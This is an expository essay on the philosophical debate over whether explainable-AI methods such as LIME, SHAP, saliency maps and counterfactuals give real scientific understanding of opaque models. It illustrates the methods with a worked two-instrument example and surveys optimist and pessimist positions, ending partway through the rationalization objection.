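# Optimism and pessimism about explainable AI in science: the philosophical debate

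## Opaque models, post-hoc explanations and the two camps

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Scientists now use machine-learning models to predict the folded shapes of proteins, replace parts of climate simulations and help estimate the parameters of the universe. Many of these models predict well even though nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Scientists who want more than a prediction also use XAI methods, which can produce, for instance, a list of the inputs that most influenced the output. Among philosophers of science, optimists think such a list can give real understanding of the model and, through it, of nature. Pessimists think it gives a misleading appearance of understanding, and that better versions of the same methods would not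 fix this.

### What a trained model is

Most of the models in this debate are trained by supervised learning, which means learning from examples whose answers are already known. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will survive. Each patient is represented by numbers called features, such as age and codes for pre-existing conditions, and the outcome to predict is called the target. A learning algorithm starts with a function that has many adjustable numbers, runs it on past patients, compares the outputs with what happened to those patients, and adjusts the numbers to bring the outputs closer. When the adjusting stops, the result is a trained model, which is a fixed function from features to a prediction. The real test is how well it predicts for new patients, whose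 outcomes were not used in training.

Explaining such a model involves three things that need to be kept apart. Let f be the real process that connects a patient's condition with survival, h the trained model that approximates f, and g the explanation, a simplified account of what h does. (Technical papers often use f for the trained model instead.) The model's reliability is how well h's predictions match what happens in the world, and the explanation's faithfulness is how correctly g describes what h does. Neither guarantees the other. A hospital might have an excellent predictor and a wrong account of how it works, or an exactly correct account of a predictor that gets half its patients wrong. Because g describes h and not f, what an explanation of the network can teach us about disease also depends on how well the network approximates the real process.

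### Why a deep network is opaque

The basic part of a neural network is the unit. As Fleisher (2022) describes it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, a unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds up the results and sends on a signal if the sum passes a threshold. Units form layers, and the signals from one layer become the inputs to the next. The layers between the input layer and the output layer are called hidden layers, and a network with at least two hidden layers counts as deep. Training changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake on the training data.

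Anyone could work out a single unit's output with pencil and paper. But the largest networks have trillions of weights, as Buijsman and Durán (2024) point out in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, and no programmer chose any of them to represent anything. The developers know how a unit works, how the units connect and which algorithm set the weights, and they can look up any weight. Yet Fleisher observes that they often cannot tell what a given unit or layer contributes to the network's success, or why the network is good at its task at all.

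Philosophers call this condition opacity, and they usually start from a definition in the older debate about computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the person's nature.

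Much depends on that proviso, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that its meaning is unclear, because one can divide a computation in many ways. If we divide it into a few large steps, each step looks relevant, but a scientist can easily know what each one delivers. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. The proposal concerns simulations, but it suits deep networks rather well, since their developers can inspect any small piece and still not understand why the network produces its outputs. So it makes sense to count as relevant whatever one would have to know to understand why the outputs arise, and to call a model opaque when its users, and often its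 makers, do not know that.

Fleisher adopts Jenna Burrell's classification, which includes two other kinds of opacity. A company may keep its code secret, and publishing it would solve that. Or a layperson may lack the training to read the code, which a technical education would solve. The philosophical debate is about the opacity that remains when the code is public and the reader is an expert.

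### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

One response to opacity is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a linear equation with a few terms. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers to use such models wherever the stakes are high instead of trying to explain black boxes. Many developers reply that deep networks are much more accurate for some tasks, such as image recognition and translation, and that they do not want to lose that accuracy.

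Those who keep the opaque model can use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure examines the trained model and produces an account of its behaviour without changing it. With an inherently interpretable model, the explanation g and the model h are the same thing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation, since it represents itself perfectly. A deep network cannot serve as its own explanation, so g has to be something simpler than h, in their words "any interpretable approximation of the original model". Simplification makes the explanation easier to understand but less faithful to the model, and much of the philosophical argument is about whether too much faithfulness is lost.

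Most post-hoc methods in common use are forms of feature attribution, which score each input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Global methods give one set of scores for the whole model, so a patient's age, for example, has the same importance for every patient. Local methods give a new set for each prediction. Another family of methods fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the opaque model's predictions and uses it as a stand-in. The families overlap, since the weights of a linear surrogate can serve as attributions.

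### The methods at work on two inputs

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example that makes the methods easy to compare. The quantity of interest in the paper is either +1 or −1, but the example also works if it can take any value.

A scientist wants to know a quantity z but has no clean measurement of it. One instrument reads x1 = z + d, where d is noise. A second instrument picks up the noise alone, x2 = d. The noise is independent of z, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. A learning algorithm with enough data will settle on

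h = x1 − x2,

because (z + d) − d = z. The model recovers z exactly, so its reliability is perfect. Suppose the instruments read x1 = 5 and x2 = 3. (Those are rather extreme readings for noise of variance 1, but they keep the arithmetic visible.) The model outputs 2, and z is indeed 2. Nobody needs an XAI method to understand a subtraction, which is what makes the example useful: one can check every answer the methods return.

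**Gradients.** A model's gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Here it is +1 for x1 and −1 for x2. *Saliency maps* apply the same idea to images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how to compute a map for a given image and class that highlights the areas of the image that bear on that class. The gradient is the same everywhere in a linear model but depends on the input values in a deep network, so a saliency map is a local explanation.

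**Local surrogates.** The best-known surrogate method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It takes the input whose prediction needs explaining, generates many altered copies, runs h on all of them, gives more weight to the copies that lie close to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, LIME picks the g that minimises

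L(h, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the mismatch between g and h, π is the weighting that favours nearby points, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the example, raising x1 from 5 to 6 takes the output from 2 to 3, and raising x2 from 3 to 4 takes it from 2 to 1. A linear surrogate that fits those points has weights +1 and −1. It is identical to h, so its faithfulness is perfect as well. For a deep network one can hope only for a rough match in a small neighbourhood, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where h is strongly non-linear even close to the input there may be no faithful linear explanation at all.

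One of their experiments shows why people want such explanations anyway. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. This problem was not visible in the accuracy figure. After seeing the explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that neither the classifier nor its test score deserved trust.

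LIME as originally built, however, uses the presence or absence of features rather than raw input values: a word is in the text or not, a patch of the image is visible or grey. If x1 and x2 can only be present (at 5 and 3) or absent (at their average, 0), the four combinations give outputs of 0, 5, −3 and 2, and the surrogate's weights are +5 and −3. The weights +1 and −1 hold for a surrogate fitted to the readings themselves. Both pairs are correct, but +1 and −1 give the effect of a unit change in each input, while +5 and −3 give the effect of having this particular reading in place of an average one.

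**Shapley values.** Lundberg and Lee use game theory to compute attributions of the second sort. Lloyd Shapley had worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over all possible joining orders. In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. One common shortcut for computing the output with an input missing is to replace that input with its average. In the example, h is 0 − 0 = 0 with both inputs missing, 5 − 0 = 5 with only x1 present, 0 − 3 = −3 with only x2 present, and 5 − 3 = 2 with both present.

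| Order of joining | What x1 adds | What x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 2 − (−3) = +5 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +5 | −3 |

The values add up to 2, which is the output minus the average output. For any linear model, you can get the same result faster by multiplying each input's weight by the difference between the input and its average. Shapley values are appealing because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that they are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The base value plus the scores must equal the model's output. A missing input must score zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, its score must not fall.

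The theorem doesn't specify what "missing" means, and the choice affects the scores. Plugging in averages is harmless when the inputs are independent, but x1 and x2 are not, since both contain d. In their official definition of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee instead use the expected output given the inputs that are present. Suppose z and d are normally distributed. Given only x1 = 5, the expected output is 2.5, because on average half of such a reading is signal. Given only x2 = 3, the expected output is 0, because the noise provides no information about z. Averaging over the two orders now gives x1 a score of (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25 and x2 a score of (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25. So the same model and readings yield +5 and −3 under one definition of "missing" and +2.25 and −0.25 under the other, and both pairs are called Shapley values.

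**Counterfactuals.** Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use counterfactual explanations instead of scores. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one. In the example, one could bring the output down from 2 to 1 by lowering x1 to 4, raising x2 to 4, or moving each by 0.5, to 4.5 and 3.5. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. The third is the shortest in a straight line, but all three tie if one adds up the changes in the separate inputs.

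These are changes to h's inputs, and they need not correspond to anything one could do in the world. If the noise rose by one, both instruments would read one higher (6 and 4), and the output would still be 2.

All four methods give x2 a role, which correctly describes the model, since h subtracts x2. But x2 by itself carries no information about z. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor variable, meaning that it helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, and an attribution method will rate age as important. A doctor who concludes from this that age is a risk factor for the disease is wrong, even though the attribution describes the model correctly.

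The model h is about as transparent as a model can be, so opacity does not cause the problem here. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models have no unambiguous interpretation until one knows how the data came about. That seems right, though the example is extreme. Wilming and colleagues say they do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target, and their analysis covers only a linear case.

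### Explanation and understanding

Whether numbers like +5 and −3 explain anything depends on what an explanation is. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, list more than ten accounts from the philosophy of science, starting with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 proposal that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature and the prior conditions. On other accounts, explaining means identifying causes or mechanisms, or bringing many facts under one pattern.

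The same paper has a good example of why an explanation is worth having even when a prediction is reliable. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cure scurvy, and the British navy began to issue a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards the cure sometimes failed, and no one knew why. Cooks had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, or the navy had bought West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, and cheap synthetic vitamin C soon followed. Until then the navy had something like a well-tested h, without an account of why it worked.

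An explanation consists of the thing being explained and the statements that explain it. Many philosophers hold that explanation is *factive*, meaning that both must be true. On that view, a story about evil spirits never explained a fever, even if people found it satisfying. Applied strictly, factivity also rules out using Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed, because Newton's physics is false, though only slightly so for bridges.

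A good explanation gives a person explanatory understanding, which is a grasp of why something is so. Fleisher adopts an account in which a person understands why P if she grasps an explanation of P. The explanation consists of information about the relevant causal patterns, and grasping it means accepting it and being able to use that information. Understanding comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but a layperson who has heard about heat and drought also has some understanding. Most philosophers who write on the topic also allow that an explanation can provide understanding even if it is partly false. Students who learn Newton's mechanics, for example, come to understand why things fall, even though the theory is not strictly true.

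*Objectual understanding* is a looser notion. It applies to a whole subject, such as the variety of proteins or the history of a war, and requires some knowledge of the subject and a grasp of how its parts are connected. According to Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, whose definition Buijsman and Durán quote, the connections may be merely logical or probabilistic. A biologist with a good classification of beetles has objectual understanding of them, even without being able to explain why any of them look as they do.

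The debate also relies on a distinction between how-possibly explanations, which show what could produce a phenomenon, and how-actually explanations, which show what does produce it. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move away once too few of their neighbours are like them, and a mixed city separates into different districts. The model on its own shows that such preferences could segregate a city. Claiming that they did so in Chicago requires evidence that people there move for that reason.

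### Who counts as an optimist

Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, place the literature on a spectrum from Optimists, who see no barrier to real explanation and understanding through XAI, to Pessimists, who find the methods suspect in principle. Andrés Páez and Fleisher are at the optimistic end. Páez denies that XAI yields explanations in the factive sense but thinks it can yield objectual understanding of a network. Fleisher compares the simplified model g to the idealized models of science.

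Emily Sullivan, who comes next, writes mainly about what networks can teach us about their subject matter. Sullivan thinks the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Juan Durán, further along the line, requires a formal relation, such as a structural match, between the explanation and the network before anyone can claim that one explains the other, and complains that nobody spells this relation out. Knoks and Raleigh think the complaint is fair against methods like LIME, and add that unless someone restricts what counts as a match, matches will be so easy to find that they mean nothing.

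The two papers at the pessimistic end are both about medicine. Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a heat map on a scan leads people to believe they know why the network reached its result without giving them a reason to believe it. They would instead base trust on evidence of reliability, a position they call computational reliabilism. Boris Babic and three co-authors oppose a legal duty to explain medical AI, and they say post-hoc methods supply "ersatz understanding".

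Knoks and Raleigh side with both camps. They see no reason in principle why a simplified account of a network could not give some genuine understanding of it, and they also think a good track record is sometimes enough for trust. Their main reservation, a serious one, is that nobody knows what a simplified account of a deep network omits, because nobody knows the full account. An economist who builds a simplified model, by contrast, decides what to leave out and so has some idea when the omission will matter.

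Buijsman and Durán divide the optimists from the pessimists differently. Their pessimists include Sanja Srećković and two co-authors, who argue that machine learning finds correlations without any theory that would supply causes, and that opacity hides even the correlations, so no one can design an experiment to follow them up. Ezequiel López-Rubio and Emanuele Ratti are pessimists about molecular biology in particular, because they think that as a model grows, people lose the ability to arrange its parts into the causal story that a mechanistic explanation needs. The optimists are Sullivan, who was in the middle in the previous grouping, and several philosophers who have studied climate science or cosmology, including Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger. Buijsman and Durán don't mention Fleisher or Babic, and they mention Páez only briefly, in a passage about understanding. They find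 the pessimists too hasty, but report that the discussion has yet to produce a causal explanation that clearly came from a machine-learning model.

Surprisingly, Boge and Mosig place Páez, the leading optimist of the first list, at the head of the critics, alongside Maya Krishnan and Stefan Buijsman. On Boge and Mosig's account, all three hold that the word "explanation" in XAI is largely misguided, because the outputs are nothing like the claims that make up an explanation in the philosopher's sense. They list Räz, Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, Sam Baron, and David Watson with Luciano Floridi as more hopeful.

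The three surveys sort people by their answers to three different questions, and someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to another, so nobody has misread Páez.

*Is the output an explanation?* This question underlies the list in Boge and Mosig, and Páez answers no. The pair "+5, −3" is not a statement, so it is neither true nor false until someone adds an interpretation, for example that x1 pushed the output five units above what an average reading would have given. A strict defender of factivity will want that added statement to be true, but for a deep network it will usually be only roughly true.

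*Does the explanation describe the model?* In the two-input example, the weights +1 and −1 describe h completely. For a deep network the description is partial, and the dispute is over how partial it can be and still give understanding. The line that Knoks and Raleigh draw mostly orders views by their answer to this question. Páez answers yes, since a rough account may be enough for objectual understanding. The fit is imperfect because they place Sullivan on the line by extension from work on a different topic, and because the two medical papers at the far end are largely about whether a clinic may trust a system. For that purpose, a long record of correct diagnoses can reasonably replace an explanation, but it is much less useful to a scientist who already trusts the predictions and wants to know why they are right.

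*Does it teach us about nature?* Buijsman and Durán ask a closely related question, whether machine-learning models can explain the phenomena they predict, with or without the help of XAI. An explanation can be correct about the model without being correct about nature. For example, the weight of −1 on x2 describes h exactly, but concluding from this that x2 is connected with z would be a mistake. Boge and Mosig allow for this difference by distinguishing a narrow sense of XAI, which concerns how an AI system works, from a broad sense, which also includes attempts to find out what real patterns in the data the system has picked up. A method may do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

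Which camp Buijsman belongs to also depends on the question. Boge and Mosig count him as a critic, but he has also argued that scientists can get causal explanations of phenomena from machine learning in a few specific cases, using techniques built for causal inference. He thinks they probably can't get them from ordinary predictive models.

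## Whether the output of these methods is an explanation at all

The dispute over the word "explanation" in XAI is largely about whether the output of these methods fits any of the accounts of explanation that philosophers had already developed. Five of those accounts are relevant here.

On Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one law of nature among its premises. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, give the example of a straight oar that looks bent in water, which follows from the laws of refraction and the fact that half the oar is submerged. Hempel later added an inductive-statistical account for cases where the law is statistical and the premises only make the event probable. On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means showing which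 causal processes led to it and where they interacted, as when a sound wave meets its inverse and the two cancel out. For new mechanists, explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of a system and what each part does, as a biology textbook does when it explains how a cell builds a protein.

On Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account, what counts as a good explanation depends on the question being asked. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The questioner may want to know why it was Adam rather than somebody else, or why he chose the apple over the pie, and a good answer to one question does not answer the other.

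### The case that networks are already explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, set aside the pragmatic account and argue that all the others apply to neural networks just as they apply to anything else. Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue on mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In testing, it agreed with expert radiologists on a four-grade scale 77 per cent of the time, and later, in a clinic, 90 per cent.

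A deductive explanation of why the network graded a particular image as dense deduces the grade from the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable grade becomes the output. For the two-instrument model of the previous section, the argument has two premises: the output is always x1 − x2, and the readings were 5 and 3. It follows that the output was 2. The same kind of argument for the mammogram network has millions of premises.

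Erasmus and colleagues hold that the length makes no difference. If a law L and some facts E entail an event x, then E and a longer set of laws L1, …, Ln that together entail L also entail x. We still have a deductive-nomological explanation, though a longer one. They argue similarly for the other accounts. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism, and a statistical argument with more premises may support its conclusion more weakly but is still a statistical argument. Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity does not make a phenomenon any less explainable. Complexity does harm understanding, because understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation.

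On this view, XAI methods *interpret* existing explanations rather than create explanations where there were none. They start from an explanation that people find hard to follow and produce another that is easier. An interpretation can be local. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" describes it for positive inputs. An interpretation can also be approximate, replacing the network's function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs. LIME's surrogate models are both local and approximate.

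The argument about complexity is logically hard to fault, but it shows only that the full list of weights, which hardly anyone was asking for, counts as an explanation. It doesn't show the same for a LIME surrogate, because Erasmus and colleagues require a deductive explanation to be sound, and the premise "the network computes this linear function" is usually false.

The value of the deductive form is also doubtful. Erasmus and colleagues consider an explanation of why salt dissolved that includes the irrelevant premise that the salt was under a hex. They accept that this premise makes the explanation much worse, but say that it is still an explanation. Räz thinks that deductive-nomological form does not count in an account's favour, because philosophers already know too many bad explanations that have it.

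### Páez's reply

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, answers Erasmus and colleagues with a dilemma. If "explanation" means the causes themselves, whether or not anyone can describe them, their thesis is trivial because every output has causes. If it means a true description of the causes, the thesis is false. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading because people who call for explainable AI want something a scientist can state. His objection therefore depends on whether he can show that no true description is available.

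His most striking argument is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights predict equally well and one cannot tell which of them produced a given output. This looks like a mistake. He cites the textbook point that training data may not single out one setting, but training still ends with one particular setting, stored in a file that anyone with access can read. The argument works only for outsiders, such as the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret.

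Páez also objects that a trained network is not a law. Hempel refused to count as a law any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and a list of weights seems to be just such a list. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the weights fix an output for every possible input, including untried ones, so the statement "for any input, the output is such-and-such" is general. Páez himself compares a model to a law of nature elsewhere in the chapter, because it admits infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. His objection would be stronger if it used another of Hempel's conditions, that laws must not refer to particular objects. A generalization about one network does refer to a particular object, as does "all the coins in this drawer are copper". Whether this disqualifies it depends on how strict one is about laws, but the answer matters little, since Páez notes that philosophers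 now regard Hempel's models as museum pieces.

His argument about the statistical account is stronger. Erasmus and colleagues use that account to explain why the mammogram network is accurate, citing its training procedure and data. But Hempel wanted to explain individual events, and we learn nothing about how a network recognised a particular cat from knowing that it usually recognises cats.

Páez argues against the causal accounts that the signals in a network are numbers, not physical quantities, and that talk of causes is therefore only an analogy. There are real causes in the chips, but he sees no way of matching events in the hardware to the network's mathematical operations. James Woodward's interventionist account, on which A causes B if intervening to change A would change B, avoids this problem. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not choose it. They thought it too pragmatic.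 Intervening on a trained network is easy, since one only has to change an input and run the model again. Sam Baron argues along these lines that counterfactual explanations can give causal understanding of a model, though within limits.

Páez also has doubts about counterfactual methods. Many of them change one input and hold the others fixed, although in the world inputs often change together. This is a serious objection to using them for advice, since someone who takes a better-paid job to get a loan also changes how long they have been with their employer. It is a much weaker objection to a claim about the model, because anyone who can run the model can set its inputs separately.

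### From "approximate" to "false"

Páez had an earlier argument that doesn't depend on Hempel's account of laws. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. An explanation must be true. Otherwise we would have to accept that Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning explained things.
2. A true explanation of an opaque model's output would require access to the model's inner workings that nobody has.
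3. XAI methods offer simplified accounts instead, and these are not true of the model.
4. So they are not explanations.
5. Understanding, however, can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map distorts distances and still helps people understand the network of lines.
6. So a simplified account can give objectual understanding of a model, as long as it is "true enough", a phrase he takes from Catherine Elgin.

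He adds that understanding a single decision is a local case of understanding the whole model, so it need not be strictly factive either.

The second step treats a lack of understanding as a lack of truth. A network's developers have access to every weight, but they lack a description of its workings that is short enough to follow. In 2019 Páez supported the step partly by saying that many deep networks are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in them. In the later chapter he accepts that a trained network does not behave stochastically.

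The third step matters more, and it fails as stated. Suppose a model outputs the square of its single input, h(x) = x². Near x = 1, a good linear surrogate is g(x) = 2x − 1. Without a margin of error, the claim that h equals g is false everywhere except at x = 1. But the two differ by (x − 1)², so it is true that for every x between 0.9 and 1.1 the output lies within 0.01 of 2x − 1. From this and the reading x = 1.05, one can deduce that the output, which is actually 1.1025, lies between 1.09 and 1.11. Every premise in that argument is true, and one of them is a generalization, so someone who insists on factivity has no reason to reject it.

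Páez supports the step in the later chapter with Rudin's remark that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would be the original model, so explanations must be wrong. This overlooks descriptions that are incomplete but true. For example, "the output rises when x1 rises" is true of h = x1 − x2, though it doesn't describe the whole function. Much of what XAI methods produce is also incomplete but true. A gradient is an exact fact about the model at one point, and one can check a counterfactual by running the model. Shapley values are exact averages, however deep the network is, if one computes them in full and fixes what "missing" means. So the charge of falsehood applies to surrogates that come without a margin of error, but not in general to the other methods.

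Margins of error can be hard to establish, though. A little algebra was enough for x², but usually nobody can prove such a bound for a deep network, and testing the surrogate at sample points gives only an estimate. A correct margin might also be so wide that the statement explains nothing. The problem is therefore one of measurement, not principle. Páez partly concedes this when he asks that simplified models be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". A user who knows how far off the surrogate can be, and over what range, has a true statement about the network, so Páez's reason for refusing to call it an explanation no longer applies.

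### What has to match

A harder problem than inaccuracy is that a model may predict well and still not explain. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, including the periods when a planet seems to move backwards across the sky, but it was wrong about why this happens. According to Knoks and Raleigh, Durán compares typical post-hoc methods with Ptolemy's model in a 2021 paper on scientific explanation in medical AI. Durán treats "explanation" as a success term, so an account that gives no genuine knowledge of why something happens is not an explanation, however well it fits.

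A surrogate can fail in this way. Suppose a third instrument always gives the same reading as the first, so that x3 = x1. Then the surrogate g = x3 − x2 matches the model h = x1 − x2 on every recorded case but misdescribes it, because h does not use x3. LIME would catch the error because it alters the inputs separately, but someone who fitted a surrogate only to the recorded data would not.

This is a good reason for Durán's demand for a formal relation between the explanation and the model. He also complains that much of XAI delivers only classifications and predictions, and that the simplicity of the methods misleads people into thinking they have an explanation. In his view, classifications are not explanations, and choosing the right information for a given audience cannot make them so, because how to deliver an explanation is a separate question from what makes something an explanation.

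The relation between g and h is sometimes stated. LIME's formula includes a term for the mismatch between their outputs, and Erasmus and colleagues write down a similar measure for a whole model, the squared difference between the two functions added up over all inputs. But these are relations between outputs, and a small mismatch on the sampled points doesn't guarantee a small mismatch elsewhere. Mattioli and colleagues, who share Durán's demand, point to formal methods that come with guarantees. An *abductive explanation*, for example, is a minimal set of input values that is sufficient for the model's output. If a bank's model refuses everyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, then "has defaulted" is sufficient for a refusal, whatever the applicant's income. The refusal follows deductively, which is close to what Hempel wanted.

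A guarantee about a model's outputs does not show how the model arrives at them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find this out by studying what the internal parts of a network do. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If they are right, Páez is wrong to say that a network has no genuine mechanism. But they present the claim about implicit explanations as a hypothesis, and it could be true of only some networks.

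### Knowing which inputs matter and knowing why

Páez makes a different complaint about feature attributions, that they show users which inputs matter but not why. He borrows Henk de Regt's example of a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no idea how, and so knows the cause without understanding the warming.

Páez cites some evidence that users of XAI are in the student's position. In one study, saliency maps did very little to help people predict a network's output for new images. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactuals were no better than no explanation. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor in a piece of advice but did not help them predict the advice in new situations. These results are a serious problem for the claim that the methods produce understanding. They don't settle whether the outputs are explanations,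 since people can hear a correct explanation of a solar eclipse and still be unable to predict the next one.

On the pragmatic account, whether an attribution explains anything depends on the question. "x1 added 5 and x2 took away 3" explains why the two-instrument model's output was 2 and not its average of 0. But explaining why the model subtracts x2 at all requires referring to the noise the two instruments share.

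Räz classifies explanations by what they explain and by what they use to explain it. Either can be the system in the world, the dataset, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes the function, or the procedure that trained the model. A saliency map uses the model to explain one output. Explaining why deep networks do so well on data they have not seen would probably require the training procedure as well, and Räz finds none of the current proposals satisfactory. The classification is useful because a method can succeed at one kind of explanation without attempting another.

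The usual objection to van Fraassen, which Räz takes seriously, is that if questioners can decide freely what is relevant, anything can explain anything. Räz answers that an explanation must be graspable and rest on facts, and that these two requirements conflict because simplifying usually sacrifices some truth. David Watson and Luciano Floridi build this conflict into what they call the explanation game. As Erasmus and colleagues describe it, the game scores a proposed explanation on how accurately it models the network's processing, how simple it is for the person who needs it, and whether the things it cites are really responsible for the output. The surrogate x3 − x2 would score very well on simplicity but badly on relevance.

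Maya Krishnan is sceptical about two tasks that Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list for philosophers: clarifying the notion of interpretability and explaining its value. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, her main reason is that a causal story about a network does not justify its output. Someone who asks why you gave a certain answer does not want to hear which of your neurons fired. Krishnan also sees interpretability as only a means to ethical and trustworthy AI, and thinks there may be better means. Erasmus and colleagues find that claim compelling but do not see why it should stop anyone from defining the term. Her argument is strongest where somebody owes a patient or a defendant a justification, and much weaker in science. A biologist who asks why a network predicts protein shapes so well is seeking understanding for its own sake,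 not a justification of the output.

### Which disagreements are verbal

Some disagreements about whether these outputs are explanations are verbal, because they disappear once people stop using the word "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues call the complete record of a network's computation an explanation, while Räz denies that a complete history of an output is one, because nobody could grasp it. Both sides accept that such a record could be accurate and that no one could take it in, so they disagree only about the word. The same is true of whether a good surrogate explains a model or only helps people understand it. Páez writes that the choice of word "becomes largely irrelevant" once people have the understanding. Boge and Mosig argue that XAI outputs can facilitate genuine scientific understanding when scientists embed them suitably in their research, and an optimist could accept that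 claim without settling what to call the outputs.

Other disagreements remain even under the ban. Two are questions of fact. One is whether anyone can know a network's weights, and those who have the model can. The other is how far a surrogate's outputs differ from its model's, and over what range of inputs, which often takes a lot of work to find out. The most important disagreement is over whether matching the model's outputs is enough, or whether an account must also be right about how the model produces them. This matters in practice, because if the first instrument breaks and the predictions go wrong, a technician who trusts g = x3 − x2 will repair the third.

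## The rationalization objection and the reply from idealized models

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without working the way the model does, and critics of post-hoc explanation think this is the normal case. LIME, for example, explains a network's prediction by fitting a linear equation that the network did not use to make the prediction. Offering that equation as the reason looks like inventing a respectable motive after the fact. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and considers it the most pressing objection of principle to XAI. He replies that scientists also learn a great deal by explaining things with models that work quite differently from what they represent.

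### Versions of the objection

Rudin's version, which Páez borrowed, is that an explanation that falls short of the full model must be inaccurate somewhere. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, are more concerned with causes. They object that post-hoc rationales are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction and may have no causal connection with it. Users then falsely believe they understand the model better, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". An inherently interpretable model avoids this because it is its own explanation. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, describe such criticism as a recent reaction to methods praised since the early days of XAI.

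Durán and Jongsma, as Knoks and Raleigh report them, complain that for all a layperson looking at a heat map knows, the software that drew it is as opaque as the network. This is only partly right for LIME. The procedure is short and public, so a technical education would remove that opacity. But even an expert who knows exactly how LIME works has to compare its linear fit with a particular network to find out whether the fit is any good.

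Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, develop the charge at greatest length. They call post-hoc explanations insincere by design, though they don't mean to treat the algorithm as a person who chooses to mislead. Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits applicants on their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance test. They made up 150 applicants and fitted two models to them. A linear model, which separates admissions from rejections with a straight line on a chart of grades and scores, got nine applicants wrong. A small neural network, which uses a curve, got six wrong. Suppose the school uses the network but explains its decisions to rejected applicants with a straight line that approximates the curve. The line and the curve almost coincide around an LSAT score of 165, but at 175 an applicant who relied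 on the line would aim for a grade average of about 3.0 when the network requires at least 3.4.

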